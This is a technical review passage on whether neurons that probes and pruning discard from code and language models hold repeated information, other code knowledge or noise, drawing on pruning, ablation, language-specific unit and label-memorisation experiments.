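In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) also took random neurons from a single layer, but they trained a new linear probe on each selection and tested it on tasks the network had not been trained for. In a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, a probe trained on a random 20% of the neurons came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10. The next table gives the share of neurons they could discard at random while keeping 90% of the full layer's accuracy.

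| Network | Neurons in the layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers (102 classes) | Pets (37 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

For ResNet50, about 205 random neurons are enough for CIFAR-10, but Flowers takes about 1,640. Most of the neurons that seem spare on CIFAR-10 are therefore needed for Flowers. Doimo and colleagues found that in networks of the same type, also trained on ImageNet, half of the neurons can't be reconstructed from the other half, even though a tenth can be enough for an easy task.

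Average accuracy can also hide some of the damage from removing neurons. When Nanda and colleagues discarded neurons, accuracy fell mostly on a few classes. A removed neuron might therefore be redundant for most classes but still needed for a few.

To explain why random selections work, they compared $k$ random neurons with the layer's top $k$ principal components, which are the weighted sums of neurons that capture the most variance. When $k$ was more than about 20% of the layer's neurons, the two did about equally well. This suggests that the main directions of variation are spread across most of the neurons. Narrow layers have less room for this repetition. When the last layer had only eight neurons, a probe needed over 90% of the layer to come close to full accuracy.

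Penalizing correlation between neurons during training made almost no difference to how many could be removed. The penalty may have been too weak, since it was tried at only one strength. But a random subset of neurons can also predict well when the neurons are hardly correlated. Suppose each of 100 neurons holds $s$ plus unrelated activity of its own with a standard deviation of 5. Any two neurons then have a correlation of only 0.04. A probe on all 100 still predicts $s$ with 97.7% accuracy, and a probe on a random 50 reaches 92%. A linear prediction from the 50 kept neurons, however, explains less than 4% of the variance of any removed neuron. The rest could be noise or a different piece of knowledge in each neuron, and the probe's accuracy on $s$ would be the same either way.

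### Fine-tuning what pruning removed from BERT

Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, fine-tuned the language model BERT on nine tasks. They removed the least important attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks for as long as the model kept 90% of its performance. Then they built a "bad" subnetwork from the removed parts, restored its pretrained weights, and fine-tuned it separately.

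| Task | Full BERT | Kept parts, retrained | "Bad" subnetwork, retrained | Random weights, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| QNLI | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| STS-B | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.14 |

The last column is a baseline for how much training can achieve in a network of the same size with no pretrained information. Over all nine tasks, the "bad" subnetworks average 0.67 and the random ones 0.52, so the pretrained parts must contribute something that training alone doesn't supply.

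But the "bad" subnetworks also contained randomly chosen surviving parts, which Prasanna and colleagues added to make them as large as the kept subnetworks. Most kept subnetworks were over half the model, so the removed parts alone were too few. If 60% of a model survived, for example, a third of its "bad" subnetwork would be surviving parts.

A second experiment reduces this problem by using much smaller subnetworks, with about 10% to 26% of the model's weights for most tasks. The "bad" subnetworks now came from the parts least likely to survive in repeated runs. On MNLI, these parts could replace the kept ones, scoring 0.77 after retraining compared with 0.76 for the parts that always survived. They could not do so on STS-B, where they scored 0.13 compared with 0.80.

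Even on MNLI, the removed parts may not have held the same information as the kept ones. Prasanna and colleagues think it more likely that the tasks are easy enough for almost any large model to learn. They also found that different heads survived when they repeated fine-tuning from different random starting points. At any stage, most heads had low importance scores, and they could have removed any of these heads about equally well. This supports the idea that the heads are interchangeable for these tasks, though heads are much larger than single neurons.

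### Random pruning of a Llama model for Python

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, ran a similar test on code. They wanted to shrink Llama-3.2-1B, a general language model, into a smaller one that only predicts Python text. They removed feed-forward units and also coordinates of the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. For each part, they estimated how much its removal would change the loss:

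$$\hat{s} = \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}\cdot(\theta^* - \theta)\right|$$

Here $L$ is the loss on Python text, $\theta$ is the original weights, and $\theta^*$ is the weights after the removal. They deleted the lowest-scoring parts, trained the model further on Python, and compared it with a model from which they had deleted parts at random.

The model pruned by score did better than the randomly pruned model at first, but the difference disappeared with training. With half its feed-forward units and a fifth of its coordinates removed, the model pruned by score took 5,365 steps to match the original model's loss of about 1.3 nats. At that point, the randomly pruned model had a loss of 1.301.

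Michaud and colleagues conclude that the features needed for Python are spread over many parts of the model instead of belonging to a separate set of "Python neurons". The result fits less well with each feature having exactly two copies, because randomly deleting half the units would then remove both copies of about a quarter of the features, and the model would have to relearn them. Features with many copies would survive random deletion much better, as would features spread thinly over hundreds of units, as in the example with 100 neurons. The recovered loss doesn't distinguish between these two possibilities.

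A simpler explanation for part of the result is that the neurons counted in the 95% figure are coordinates, and choosing coordinates by their estimated scores may have been little better than choosing them at random. The correlation between the logarithms of the estimated scores and of the true effects of removal was only 0.05 for coordinates. For feed-forward units, the two agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.80.

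### Compensation without retraining

Models can also make up for damage immediately. In *The Hydra Effect (2023)*, researchers disabled an attention layer while a language model was recalling facts, and another attention layer increased its effect on the output. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models (2024)* finds similar compensation for individual attention heads in several models, on text from the training distribution. This compensation is imperfect and noisy, and its size varies between heads.

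Since no weights change, the model must already contain whatever produces the compensation. Sometimes this is a real backup. *Every Ablation Is a Dose (2026)* reviews earlier work on how a model chooses the name that completes a sentence. When researchers disable the heads that normally supply the name, backup heads take over. These backup heads repeat information in a useful sense, but their activity might hardly correlate with that of the main heads in the undamaged model, because they become active only when the main heads fail. Clustering or regression on stored activations could therefore miss them.

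A model can also compensate for a removed part without having a second copy of its information. Suppose that an attention head adds 10 to the score of the right word, which causes later feed-forward units to subtract 6. If the head is disabled, those units no longer subtract, so the score falls by 4 instead of 10. The model seems to have repaired 60% of the damage, although no other part holds the head's information. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* traces this kind of erasure to a small number of feed-forward units. Normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size, can have a similar effect by enlarging the contributions that remain.

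### What retraining can create

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) removed the neurons that seemed most important. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to recognise names of people, places and organisations. They then used the probeless method to rank its neurons by their response to place names, and deleted the top half. The F1 score fell from 0.937 to 0.034, then rose to 0.915 after two epochs of retraining.

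After retraining, the neurons that responded most to place names were concentrated in an earlier layer and tended to be ones that had responded to related words before. One neuron's top five words originally included "Bronze" and "Egyptian", and after two epochs they included "Damascus" and "Maltese". Lo and colleagues suggest that such neurons were "primed" for relearning, but warn that the relationship is not yet clear.

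The quick recovery does not show that there were hidden copies, because the model may have relearned the task from the training data. The data contain 7,140 labelled place names, and the original model needed only three epochs to learn the whole task, compared with two for the recovery. In DistilGPT2, another small model, deleting random neurons lowered the F1 score from 0.443 to 0.219, while deleting the supposed place-name neurons lowered it only from 0.434 to 0.385. The ranking may therefore have missed many of the neurons that this model relied on.

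Retraining is weak evidence of repetition because the remaining neurons change and may gain information they didn't hold before. A probe trained on fixed activations avoids this problem. An experiment that requires retraining also needs a control that shows how much the model could learn from scratch.

Michaud and colleagues compared pruned versions of the Llama model with new networks trained from scratch. The pruned models generally needed much less data to reach a given loss on Python, so a good deal of useful information must have survived the pruning. That information could have been general knowledge of text and code that made the rest quicker to relearn.

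The researchers ran a stricter control on an artificial task, in which small networks had to decide whether an odd number of certain bits were switched on. The full skill combined three simpler ones and was very hard to learn without practising those first. After pruning, the researchers trained the networks on the full skill for just 1,000 steps, which they say is too short to learn it from scratch. The networks recovered the skill even at levels of pruning that had destroyed their performance, so part of the mechanism must have survived. But this doesn't show that the surviving part duplicated anything deleted. For example, the remaining neurons may have kept two of the three simpler skills and relearned the third.

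## What evidence is there that the removed neurons hold other knowledge of code?

A code model is pretrained to predict all kinds of code. Predicting code well depends on the grammar of several languages, the conventions of many libraries and some record of what each variable holds. A probe for one label uses very little of this information, so the removed neurons could hold the rest.

If the removed neurons hold other knowledge of code, a model that loses them should do worse on other tasks, in other programming languages or on code from unfamiliar projects. These losses should be small if the neurons hold only repeated information, and there should be none if they hold only noise.

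Comparing the neurons kept for different tasks gives weak evidence that removed neurons hold other knowledge of code. In CodeBERT, Sharma and colleagues kept 409 neurons for token labelling and 9 for clone detection, so at least 400 of the neurons kept for the first task were removed for the second. But they had fine-tuned CodeBERT for clone detection, which may have changed what those neurons do. Experiments that delete parts of a model and then test several abilities give better evidence.

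### Deleting units from Qwen2.5-Coder

Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, deleted feed-forward units from four language models. They used the 1.5-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of both Qwen2.5-Coder, which specialises in code, and Qwen2.5-Math.

For the code models, the target task was Python programming. The "distractor" tasks were answering questions about an English passage and everyday conversation. The researchers ran 800 prompts of each kind through the model and recorded the average absolute activation of every unit. They then gave unit $n$ a selectivity score:

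$$S_n = \frac{\mu_{\text{target},n}-\mu_{\text{distractor},n}}{\sigma_n+\epsilon}$$

The numerator is the difference between the unit's average activations on the two kinds of prompt, $\sigma_n$ is its standard deviation over all prompts, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A negative score means the unit is more active on English questions and conversation than on programming. Siam and colleagues deleted the units with the lowest scores in every layer, from about 5% to about 35% of the total.

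The researchers tested the code models on HumanEval, a set of 164 problems in which the model writes a Python function and hidden tests check it. The table converts the reported percentages into the number of problems solved.

| Units deleted | 1.5B model | 1.5B, then fine-tuned | 7B model | 7B, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 103 (62.8%) | | 140 (85.4%) | |
| 5% | 78 (47.6%) | 80 (48.8%) | 134 (81.7%) | 136 (82.9%) |
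| 10% | 74 (45.1%) | 83 (50.6%) | 130 (79.3%) | 135 (82.3%) |
| 15% | 63 (38.4%) | 84 (51.2%) | 122 (74.4%) | 136 (82.9%) |
| 20% | 54 (32.9%) | 73 (44.5%) | 108 (65.9%) | 128 (78.0%) |
| 25% | 36 (22.0%) | 71 (43.3%) | 98 (59.8%) | 128 (78.0%) |
| 30% | 32 (19.5%) | 53 (32.3%) | 84 (51.2%) | 118 (72.0%) |
| 35% | 11 (6.7%) | 51 (31.1%) | 71 (43.3%) | 112 (68.3%) |

Each figure comes from a single run with one attempt per problem. The six problems that the 7B model lost at 5% could be due to chance, but the 25 that the 1.5B model lost probably aren't. The 1.5B mathematics model lost much less at the same level, falling from 84.0% to 82.5% on its own benchmark.

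Siam and colleagues tried deleting two random selections of units, which did more harm than deleting the least selective units in every model and at every level. Deleting the most selective units was far worse. The models were close to failing when about 5% of these units were gone, and they solved nothing at around 10%.

The distractor tasks showed the opposite pattern. On these tasks, the researchers measured how closely a pruned model's answers matched the original model's. Deleting the least selective units changed the answers most, while deleting the most selective units left them fairly stable, even when the model could no longer do its target task. The two groups of units therefore contribute to different abilities, and neither group is all noise.

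But the other ability in this experiment is English question answering and conversation, so the result doesn't show that the deleted units held other knowledge *of code*. Siam and colleagues even avoided using mathematics as a distractor for the code models, because earlier work suggests that mathematics and programming share underlying structure. A similar experiment with two code tasks, for example bug detection as the target and code search as the distractor, would address the question much more directly.

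The selectivity score also explains some of the damage to programming. It compares a unit's activations on target and distractor prompts but does not measure how useful the unit is. In Siam and colleagues' example, a unit with an activation of 0.5 on the target and 0.8 on the distractors can get the same score as one with 0.1 and 0.4, although the first is much more active on the target. The method therefore deletes some units that contribute to both the target and the distractors.

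Fine-tuning on about 7,000 programming examples recovered 41 of the 69 problems that the 7B model had lost when 35% of its units were removed. As in other retraining experiments, the model may have relearned these skills from the new examples. Siam and colleagues do not report a score for an unpruned model after the same fine-tuning. The 1.5B model solved 80 to 84 problems after fine-tuning, whether it had lost 5%, 10% or 15% of its units, so the fine-tuning data may have limited its score more than the missing units did.

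### Why 5% matters here and 95% did not matter to a probe

The small model solved almost a quarter fewer problems with 5% of its units deleted, yet probes did well without 95% of the neurons. One reason is that a neuron left out of a probe's input has still contributed to later layers, whereas deleting a unit removes that contribution.

The tasks also differ in how easily small errors turn into failures. Clone detection requires one choice between two answers, but a program of 100 tokens requires 100 acceptable choices. If each choice independently has a 99.8% chance of being acceptable, the whole program has an 82% chance of being right. At 99.5% per token, that chance falls to 61%. A loss of 0.3 points per token would be hard to notice in token labelling, but here it lowers the chance of a correct program by 21 points.

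The percentages also measure different things, because the 95% figure counts the same coordinates once per layer, while feed-forward units have separate weights in every layer. Finally, researchers train a new probe to make the best use of the remaining neurons, whereas a pruned model uses weights learned when all its units were present.

A drop in HumanEval scores is weak evidence that the removed neurons hold other knowledge of code, because removing neurons could also lower scores by disrupting the model in general. A loss in one ability but not others is stronger evidence.

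### Units for one programming language

Yin and colleagues found losses of this kind between programming languages. They scored each unit for each language by multiplying its absolute activation by the absolute gradient of the loss, which estimates how sensitive the model's predictions are to that unit. They counted a unit as specific to a language if it ranked in the top 1% and its score for that language was at least 1.5 times its score for any other.

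They then set these units to zero in Llama-3.1-8B, a general language model, and tested it on programming problems in five languages. The table shows the percentage of problems the model solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Units set to zero | C++ | Java | Python | Go | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 47.6 | 49.4 | 46.3 | 34.8 | 40.9 |
| 315 Go units | 38.4 | 49.4 | 44.5 | 4.3 | 43.9 |
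| 315 random units | 42.7 | 53.7 | 48.2 | 32.9 | 42.7 |
| 4,656 Python units | 29.3 | 36.6 | 7.9 | 26.8 | 9.1 |
| 4,656 random units | 36.6 | 40.2 | 37.8 | 31.1 | 37.2 |

Removing the 315 Go units, which are 0.023% of the total, leaves the model hardly able to write Go but has little effect on its Python or Java. A test on only Python or Java would therefore suggest that the model doesn't need these units. This is good evidence that units with little effect on one code task can be essential to another, and the random control makes general damage an unlikely explanation.

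The experiment doesn't prove that the 315 units store knowledge of Go, because they might only indicate that the current file is in Go, while other units hold the grammar and depend on that signal. Yin and colleagues also selected the units for their importance to Go rather than starting with everything that a Python task can do without, so the experiment gives no estimate of how much of a typical removed set is knowledge of this sort.

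The Python row shows that units called "language-specific" can also affect other languages. Zeroing the Python units in Llama-3.1-8B disabled JavaScript almost as thoroughly as Python. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, however, zeroing 9,400 Python units lowered Python from 76.8% to 43.9% but JavaScript only from 98.2% to 97.0%.

Kargaran and colleagues looked at more languages with a different method. For each feed-forward unit, they measured the probability $p^z$ that it is active on text in language $z$, using eleven programming and markup languages and English. They rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1 and computed their entropy:

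$$\text{LAPE} = -\sum_z p'^z \log p'^z$$

A unit equally active in all twelve languages has the highest possible entropy, $\log 12 \approx 2.48$. A unit active on 60% of Go tokens and 5% of tokens in every other language has an entropy of 1.84. Kargaran and colleagues selected units with low entropy and switched them off.

In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off the units selected for one language mostly worsened predictions of text in that language. The separation was weaker for Java and C#, which the model represents much like several other languages. In CodeLlama-7B, which was trained further, mainly on code, the researchers found clearly separate units only for English. When they switched off more than 12,500 units selected for one programming language, predictions sometimes worsened more for other languages than for that one. They suggest that CodeLlama's units for programming languages are highly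 shared. If so, the units removed from such a model would contain less knowledge specific to one language.

The entropy method may miss some specialised units. When Yin and colleagues tried it on Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the 1,260 units it selected for Go lowered the Go score only from 34.8% to 33.9%, while the C++ score fell further, from 47.6% to 40.8%. A unit can be active mainly on one language without affecting the model's predictions, and a unit active on every language can matter more for one of them. Kargaran and colleagues also warn that the method depends heavily on its thresholds.

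They found that the units exclusive to one language were mostly in the top three of the 32 layers, where the model turns its internal representation into output. Sharma and colleagues could drop all the upper layers of three models for token labelling. If those models have the same arrangement, this would remove the units exclusive to one language. CodeGPT-Python might have it because it writes code, although it was pretrained on only one programming language. GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder are less likely to have it because they are much smaller encoders.

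### Pruning for code and for one language

Another approach is to prune a model for one kind of text and test it on another. Siam and colleagues cite Pochinkov and Schoots, who used selective pruning to degrade chosen skills. Puccioni, Farshin and colleagues (2025), in *Deriving Coding-Specific Sub-Models from LLMs using Resource-Efficient Pruning*, instead tried to preserve one skill. They removed individual weights rather than whole neurons, using a method called Wanda. Wanda multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of the activation it receives, measured on 128 sample texts, and sets the weights with the lowest products to zero.

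General English web text, the standard sample text for pruning, never gave the best result on any task for any of the four models. Models pruned with code samples did slightly better on mathematics than other models not pruned for mathematics, and models pruned with mathematics samples likewise did slightly better on code.

Puccioni and colleagues removed half the weights from CodeLlama-13B in four separate runs, each using samples from a different programming language. The scores are the percentage of problems solved within ten attempts.

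| Samples used for pruning | Python | Java | C++ | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (full model) | 71.0 | 68.3 | 64.1 | 67.7 |
| Python | 61.0 | 55.2 | 54.2 | 59.3 |
| Java | 56.1 | 60.1 | 54.2 | 55.6 |
| C++ | 56.0 | 54.2 | 57.1 | 56.3 |
| JavaScript | 56.7 | 55.7 | 50.9 | 60.2 |

In every language, the model pruned with that language's samples scored highest. On average, scores fell 8.2 points when the samples were in the language being tested and 12.4 points when they were in another. The extra 4.2 points are the best estimate here of the loss from pruning for the wrong language. So some weights that look dispensable for one language matter for another, but the pruned models kept about four fifths of their ability even in languages they weren't pruned for.

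The real effect of language could be even smaller, because the samples came from different datasets and the Python samples were instructions with answers. Text style may therefore account for part of the difference. With this method, most of what the removed half of the weights contributed to other languages was either available elsewhere in the model or not needed for these problems.

The method of selection can matter more than the language. *SecRL-Prune* (2026) compares a new method for pruning feed-forward blocks in code models with an existing one, PruneNet. At 10% compression, the new method preserved about 80–85% of the original models' average coding score, while PruneNet preserved 45–72%. A large loss after pruning may therefore be due to poor selection, and a small loss may only mean that the pruning didn't remove the units used for the benchmark.

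### Losses that a good test score can hide

Work on image classifiers has shown that average accuracy can hide what a network has lost. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, pruned networks as they trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and tested whether each class had gained or lost more accuracy than the average.

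| Weights removed | Accuracy | Classes with a significantly different change |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.7% | |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 |

The significance test has a 5% error rate, so it would flag about 50 classes by chance. The number flagged at 30% is barely above that, but the number at 50% is clearly higher, even though average accuracy fell by less than a point. Some of the flagged classes gained relative to the average, but the losses were larger and affected fewer classes.

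Hooker and colleagues also identified images for which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from that of the unpruned networks. At 90% pruning, these were about a tenth of the test images. Even the unpruned networks got only 39.8% of them right, compared with 76.8% of all images. In a study with 85 people, 44% of a sample of these images required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the other images. But 20% had wrong or inadequate labels, compared with 9% of the others, so pruning may have removed some memorised errors along with real knowledge.

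In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) tested pruned networks on altered images. They measured each network's "prune potential", the largest share of it that they could remove while maintaining its original performance on a given test. Although they retrained the networks after each round of pruning, the prune potential varied a great deal between tests and could fall sharply when they added noise to the images or changed the weather, contrast or brightness. The parts that seemed redundant on ordinary images were therefore useful on altered ones. Including altered images in training restored some of this robustness.

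The "95% redundant" figure for code models is a prune potential measured on one kind of test. In defect detection, the test functions come from the same two projects as the training functions. Sharma and colleagues' Python experiment tested on a different kind of code, but labeling tokens requires too little context for this to be a hard test.

More recent experiments show similar hidden losses on harder tasks. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several language models and fine-tuned the pruned models on answers written by the originals. A pruned Llama-3.1-8B kept nearly 90% of its performance on multiple-choice and similar tests, but only 63.4% on tests that required it to write an answer, such as a program.

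This gap could come entirely from small errors accumulating over a long answer. To check, Shrestha and colleagues removed one layer at a time and gave the model 200 short arithmetic questions, scoring only the first token of each answer. Removing some middle layers still made the model much worse, so it had lost arithmetic ability itself. In Qwen-2.5-7B, removing layer 23 sharply increased the number of programs with unbalanced parentheses. A classification test would not detect either loss. However, each experiment removed a whole layer, which contains far too many neurons for the results to show which ones mattered.

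### Shortcuts and edited programs

The kept neurons may also do well because they use a superficial cue that happens to fit the test data. In that case, the removed neurons could hold a sounder way of solving the same task.

Rabin and colleagues studied such cues in 2021 using delta debugging, in which an algorithm deletes pieces of a program one at a time and restores any whose removal changes the model's prediction. It stops when it can delete nothing more. The remaining code is enough to produce the prediction, even if it is no longer a valid program. In Sharma and colleagues' summary, Rabin and colleagues concluded that models may rely on "very few features leveraging simple syntactic patterns". Sharma and colleagues cite other work in which models attended mainly to keywords and data types and relied too much on semicolons.

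These findings concern the input, so they don't show which neurons represent the cue. A model can also make the same prediction from a fragment as from the whole program, but for different reasons. Sharma and colleagues point out that deleting tokens can change a model's activations, partly because many models encode each token's position.

An invented example shows how a cue could affect the choice of neurons. Suppose the task is to decide whether a function closes the file it opens, and the functions that do so in one project usually have "safe" in their names. Neuron N responds to the name and is right 98% of the time. Neuron F tracks the file through the function and is right 97% of the time. Both neurons take only the values +1 and −1, the two answers are equally common, and the neurons' errors are independent.

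Adding F to N doesn't make a probe more accurate, because N is more likely to be right when the two disagree, so F is removed. On this project, the correlation between the two neurons is $0.96 \times 0.94 \approx 0.90$, so N predicts 81% of F's variance, and a regression would count F as mostly repeated information. If someone renames every function at random, N is right only half the time and its correlation with F drops to zero, but F is still right 97% of the time. F would then count as other knowledge of code, even though its activity hasn't changed.

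Meaning-preserving edits, such as renaming an identifier or reordering two independent statements, change a program's text but not what it does. Sharma and colleagues cite a study by Rabin and colleagues as evidence that even small edits of this kind can make code models generalise less well. To find out whether the removed neurons would help, a researcher could train one probe on the kept neurons and another on all the neurons, then test both on edited programs. A larger drop in performance for the first probe would suggest that the removed neurons hold something useful that the kept ones lack. If both probes dropped equally, the whole model might depend on a cue that the edits changed, or the second probe might have learned to rely on that cue even though better information was available.

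Sharma and colleagues don't report such a test, but Yin and colleagues ran part of one on whole layers. They replaced the names of variables, parameters and fields with random strings and kept only the functions that still passed their original tests. They compared each layer's average activations before and after the renaming. The activations changed least in the middle of the models, at layers 8 to 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and layers 31 to 43 in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Roughly the same layers gave similar activations for programs that solve the same problem in different languages.

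In these models, a probe might therefore lose less accuracy after renaming if the kept neurons come from the middle layers rather than from the embedding layer alone. But similar activations don't guarantee equal accuracy, since a small change in the average activation could still move a program across the probe's decision boundary.

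## What evidence is there that the removed neurons hold noise?

In several runs, probes became more accurate after Sharma and colleagues took neurons away from them. They suggest that this may have removed noise from the network, though they add that the smaller sets may rely on superficial cues. "Noise" can mean at least four different things here:

- *Memorised errors*: the model has learned the wrong label of a particular training example by heart.
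- *Unrelated activity*: the neuron varies, but not with any property of code that matters for a task. The artificial neuron D is like this.
- *Interference*: the activity disturbs one task but helps with another. The $u$ in the artificial neuron M is an example.
- *Overfitting*: the probe has so many inputs that it fits accidental patterns in its training examples.

Noise is defined here as whatever helps on no task, and only unrelated activity fully meets that definition. Memorised errors come close, since a wrong label doesn't help with new code. Interference is other knowledge of code that hinders the task. Overfitting depends on how many inputs the probe has, regardless of what they contain.

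Even unrelated activity in a trained model isn't random, because the model computes the same activations every time it is given the same text, apart from rounding differences. A real counterpart of D would be a fixed but arbitrary function of the text, perhaps left over from the random weights at the start of training.

### Training code models on wrong labels

To support the noise explanation, Sharma and colleagues cite an experiment on memorised errors. In *Memorization and Generalization in Neural Code Intelligence Models* (2021; journal version 2023), Rabin, Alipour and colleagues corrupted 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training data for six types of code model. For example, they gave a method the name of a different method, or marked a buggy function as correct. No general rule predicts a randomly chosen name, so a model can only get it right by remembering the example.

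Code2Vec and Code2Seq both predict a method's name from its body. Code2Vec reached almost the same training score at every level of corruption, but Code2Seq could not fit the corrupted data perfectly. Rabin and colleagues attribute the difference to model size. On the smallest dataset, which has 10,000 methods, Code2Vec has about 62.5 million weights and Code2Seq about 3.8 million, or roughly 6,250 and 380 per method.

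CodeBERT, which is also one of the seven models in the neuron study, could memorise corrupted labels too. Rabin and colleagues fine-tuned it to judge whether an English description matches a Ruby function. Its training accuracy on partly corrupted labels approached its accuracy on the original ones, while its accuracy on clean validation data fell. Corrupting 100% of the labels is a special case because it reverses every label, so the model has nothing to memorise and learns the reversed task.

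This is good evidence that code models can memorise errors. But Rabin and colleagues measured each model as a whole (its accuracy, its confidence and how unevenly its loss was spread over examples), so their results don't show which neurons hold the memorised labels or whether a probe would discard those neurons. They also couldn't tell how much the models memorise when trained on the original data, which may contain errors of its own.

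Memorised labels also can't explain the higher accuracy on token labelling. For that task, Sharma and colleagues used pretrained models without fine-tuning them, so the models had never seen the token labels. Memorisation is a more plausible explanation for defect detection and code search, where fine-tuning exposed the models to any wrong labels in the data.

### Where a network keeps memorised labels

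Experiments on image classifiers provide more direct evidence about neurons. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) gave 10% of the training images a wrong label and trained networks until they reproduced nearly all the labels, right and wrong. They took 1,000 correctly labelled and 1,000 mislabelled images from CIFAR-10. For each image, they zeroed the most important neuron, then the next, until the network's answer changed. A neuron here is usually a channel, a grid of activations that detects one pattern across the image.

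Maini and colleagues had to zero 5.1 neurons on average to change the network's prediction for a mislabelled image, and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. Both sets of neurons were scattered over several layers, mostly the same ones. Zeroing the neurons for a mislabelled image also reduced accuracy on the rest of the training set less. A memorised error therefore depends on only a few neurons, but they found no separate part of the network that stores such errors.

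Memorised errors can also be repeated information. Maini and colleagues reset one layer to its starting weights, froze the others and retrained that layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, even though the layer had been retrained without them. The other layers must have held enough information to reproduce the errors. Under the definitions used for code, a removed neuron could exactly repeat a kept neuron and still hold only memorised errors.

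Maini and colleagues then changed the training so that memorisation would go to chosen neurons. Some neurons were always active, while others were active only when the network was training on particular images. After training, the researchers switched off the second group:

| Data | Mislabelled training images, before and after | Correctly labelled training images, before and after | New images, before and after |
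|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3%, 3.1% | 99.9%, 90.8% | 79.3%, 82.7% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100%, 0.1% | 100%, 99.2% | 99.0%, 99.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.6%, 1.4% | 99.9%, 95.8% | 89.5%, 89.6% |

The first two columns of percentages show how often the network gave the label it was trained on. On CIFAR-10, removing the neurons reserved for memorisation raised accuracy on new images by 3.4 points, so removing memorised errors can improve a network. On the other two datasets, the gain was 0.3 points or less. The network also forgot about 9% of the correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images. Many of these were unusual but valid examples, so the neurons designed to hold errors also held some real knowledge.

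Memorisation may not follow the same pattern in language models. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) trained transformers to memorise wrong labels on 12 language classification tasks and found that how they memorised the labels depended on the task. According to *SoK* (2023), a review of memorisation research, several studies agree that memorisation can be traced to parts of a network but disagree about which parts.

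### Higher accuracy with fewer neurons

The main evidence for noise in code models comes from probes that improved after losing inputs. These are some of the largest gains in the 2024 tables:

| Model and task | Score with all 9,984 neurons | Score after removal | What the probe kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, token labelling | 74.6% | 83.8% | 116 neurons chosen by clustering |
| UniXcoder, token labelling | 84.0% | 94.5% | the 768 neurons of the embedding layer |
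| RoBERTa, defect detection | 48.4% | 57.5% | 1,977 neurons chosen by clustering |
| CodeGPT-Python, clone detection | 0.751 | 0.824 | everything except the top layer |

In Sharma and colleagues' table, CodeGPT-Python improves on clone detection, as noted above, and CodeGPT-Java rises from 0.778 to 0.811 with clustering. They nevertheless write that clone detection shows no gains, and infer that noise doesn't affect those models. On defect detection, RoBERTa's first probe did worse than guessing, so its gain mostly shows that the first probe had failed.

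The removed neurons alone can't explain this kind of gain. The 9,984 neurons include all 768 in UniXcoder's embedding layer, so a probe trained on all of them could give the other 9,216 a weight of zero and also score 94.5%. It scored 84.0% because training didn't find those weights. Overfitting, unsuitable training settings and lucky selection can all cause this, even if the removed neurons contain valuable knowledge.

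**Overfitting.** Linear regression shows how little the content of the extra inputs matters. Suppose a probe has $p$ normally distributed inputs and $n$ training examples, and its weights minimise the squared error without any penalty. On new examples, its average error exceeds the smallest achievable error by a proportion of about

$$\frac{p}{n-p-1}$$

The formula depends on the number of inputs, not on what they hold, so if the task is to predict $s$, adding C (real knowledge of $u$) increases the error exactly as much as adding D (noise). For the 12,000 training tokens, 116 inputs would increase the error by 1% and 9,984 by about 495%. Using all 9,984 neurons would increase the error by 125% in code search, 103% in defect detection and 14% in clone detection, which has the most training examples.

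The actual probes use logistic regression with small penalties and stop after ten passes through the data, so these percentages overstate the harm. The formula still shows why BERT could do better with 116 neurons even if none of the others held noise. The low accuracy on the control task doesn't rule out this explanation. After Sharma and colleagues filtered the tokens, memorizing training words could no longer help much on the test, but fitting chance patterns in those words could still lower accuracy.

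Overfitting explains the clone detection results less well. Dropping CodeGPT-Python's top layer removes only 7.7% of the inputs and hardly changes the formula's result, yet the score rises by 0.073. The top layer may interfere with this task, or the probe on all the neurons may have trained badly.

**Training settings.** Every probe used the same settings, including Adam, a standard training algorithm, with a learning rate of 0.001. Adam's first step changes each weight by about 0.001, whatever the number of inputs. If a typical activation has a size of 0.5, the first step can change a class's score by up to

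$$0.001 \times 0.5 \times 9{,}984 \approx 5$$

This would multiply the odds of that class by about 150. With 116 inputs, the same step changes the score by at most 0.06 and the odds by about 6%. A learning rate that suits a small probe could therefore make the training of a large one unstable. Nobody has shown that this happened here, but if it did, it would lower the full probes' scores and make those scores vary between runs.

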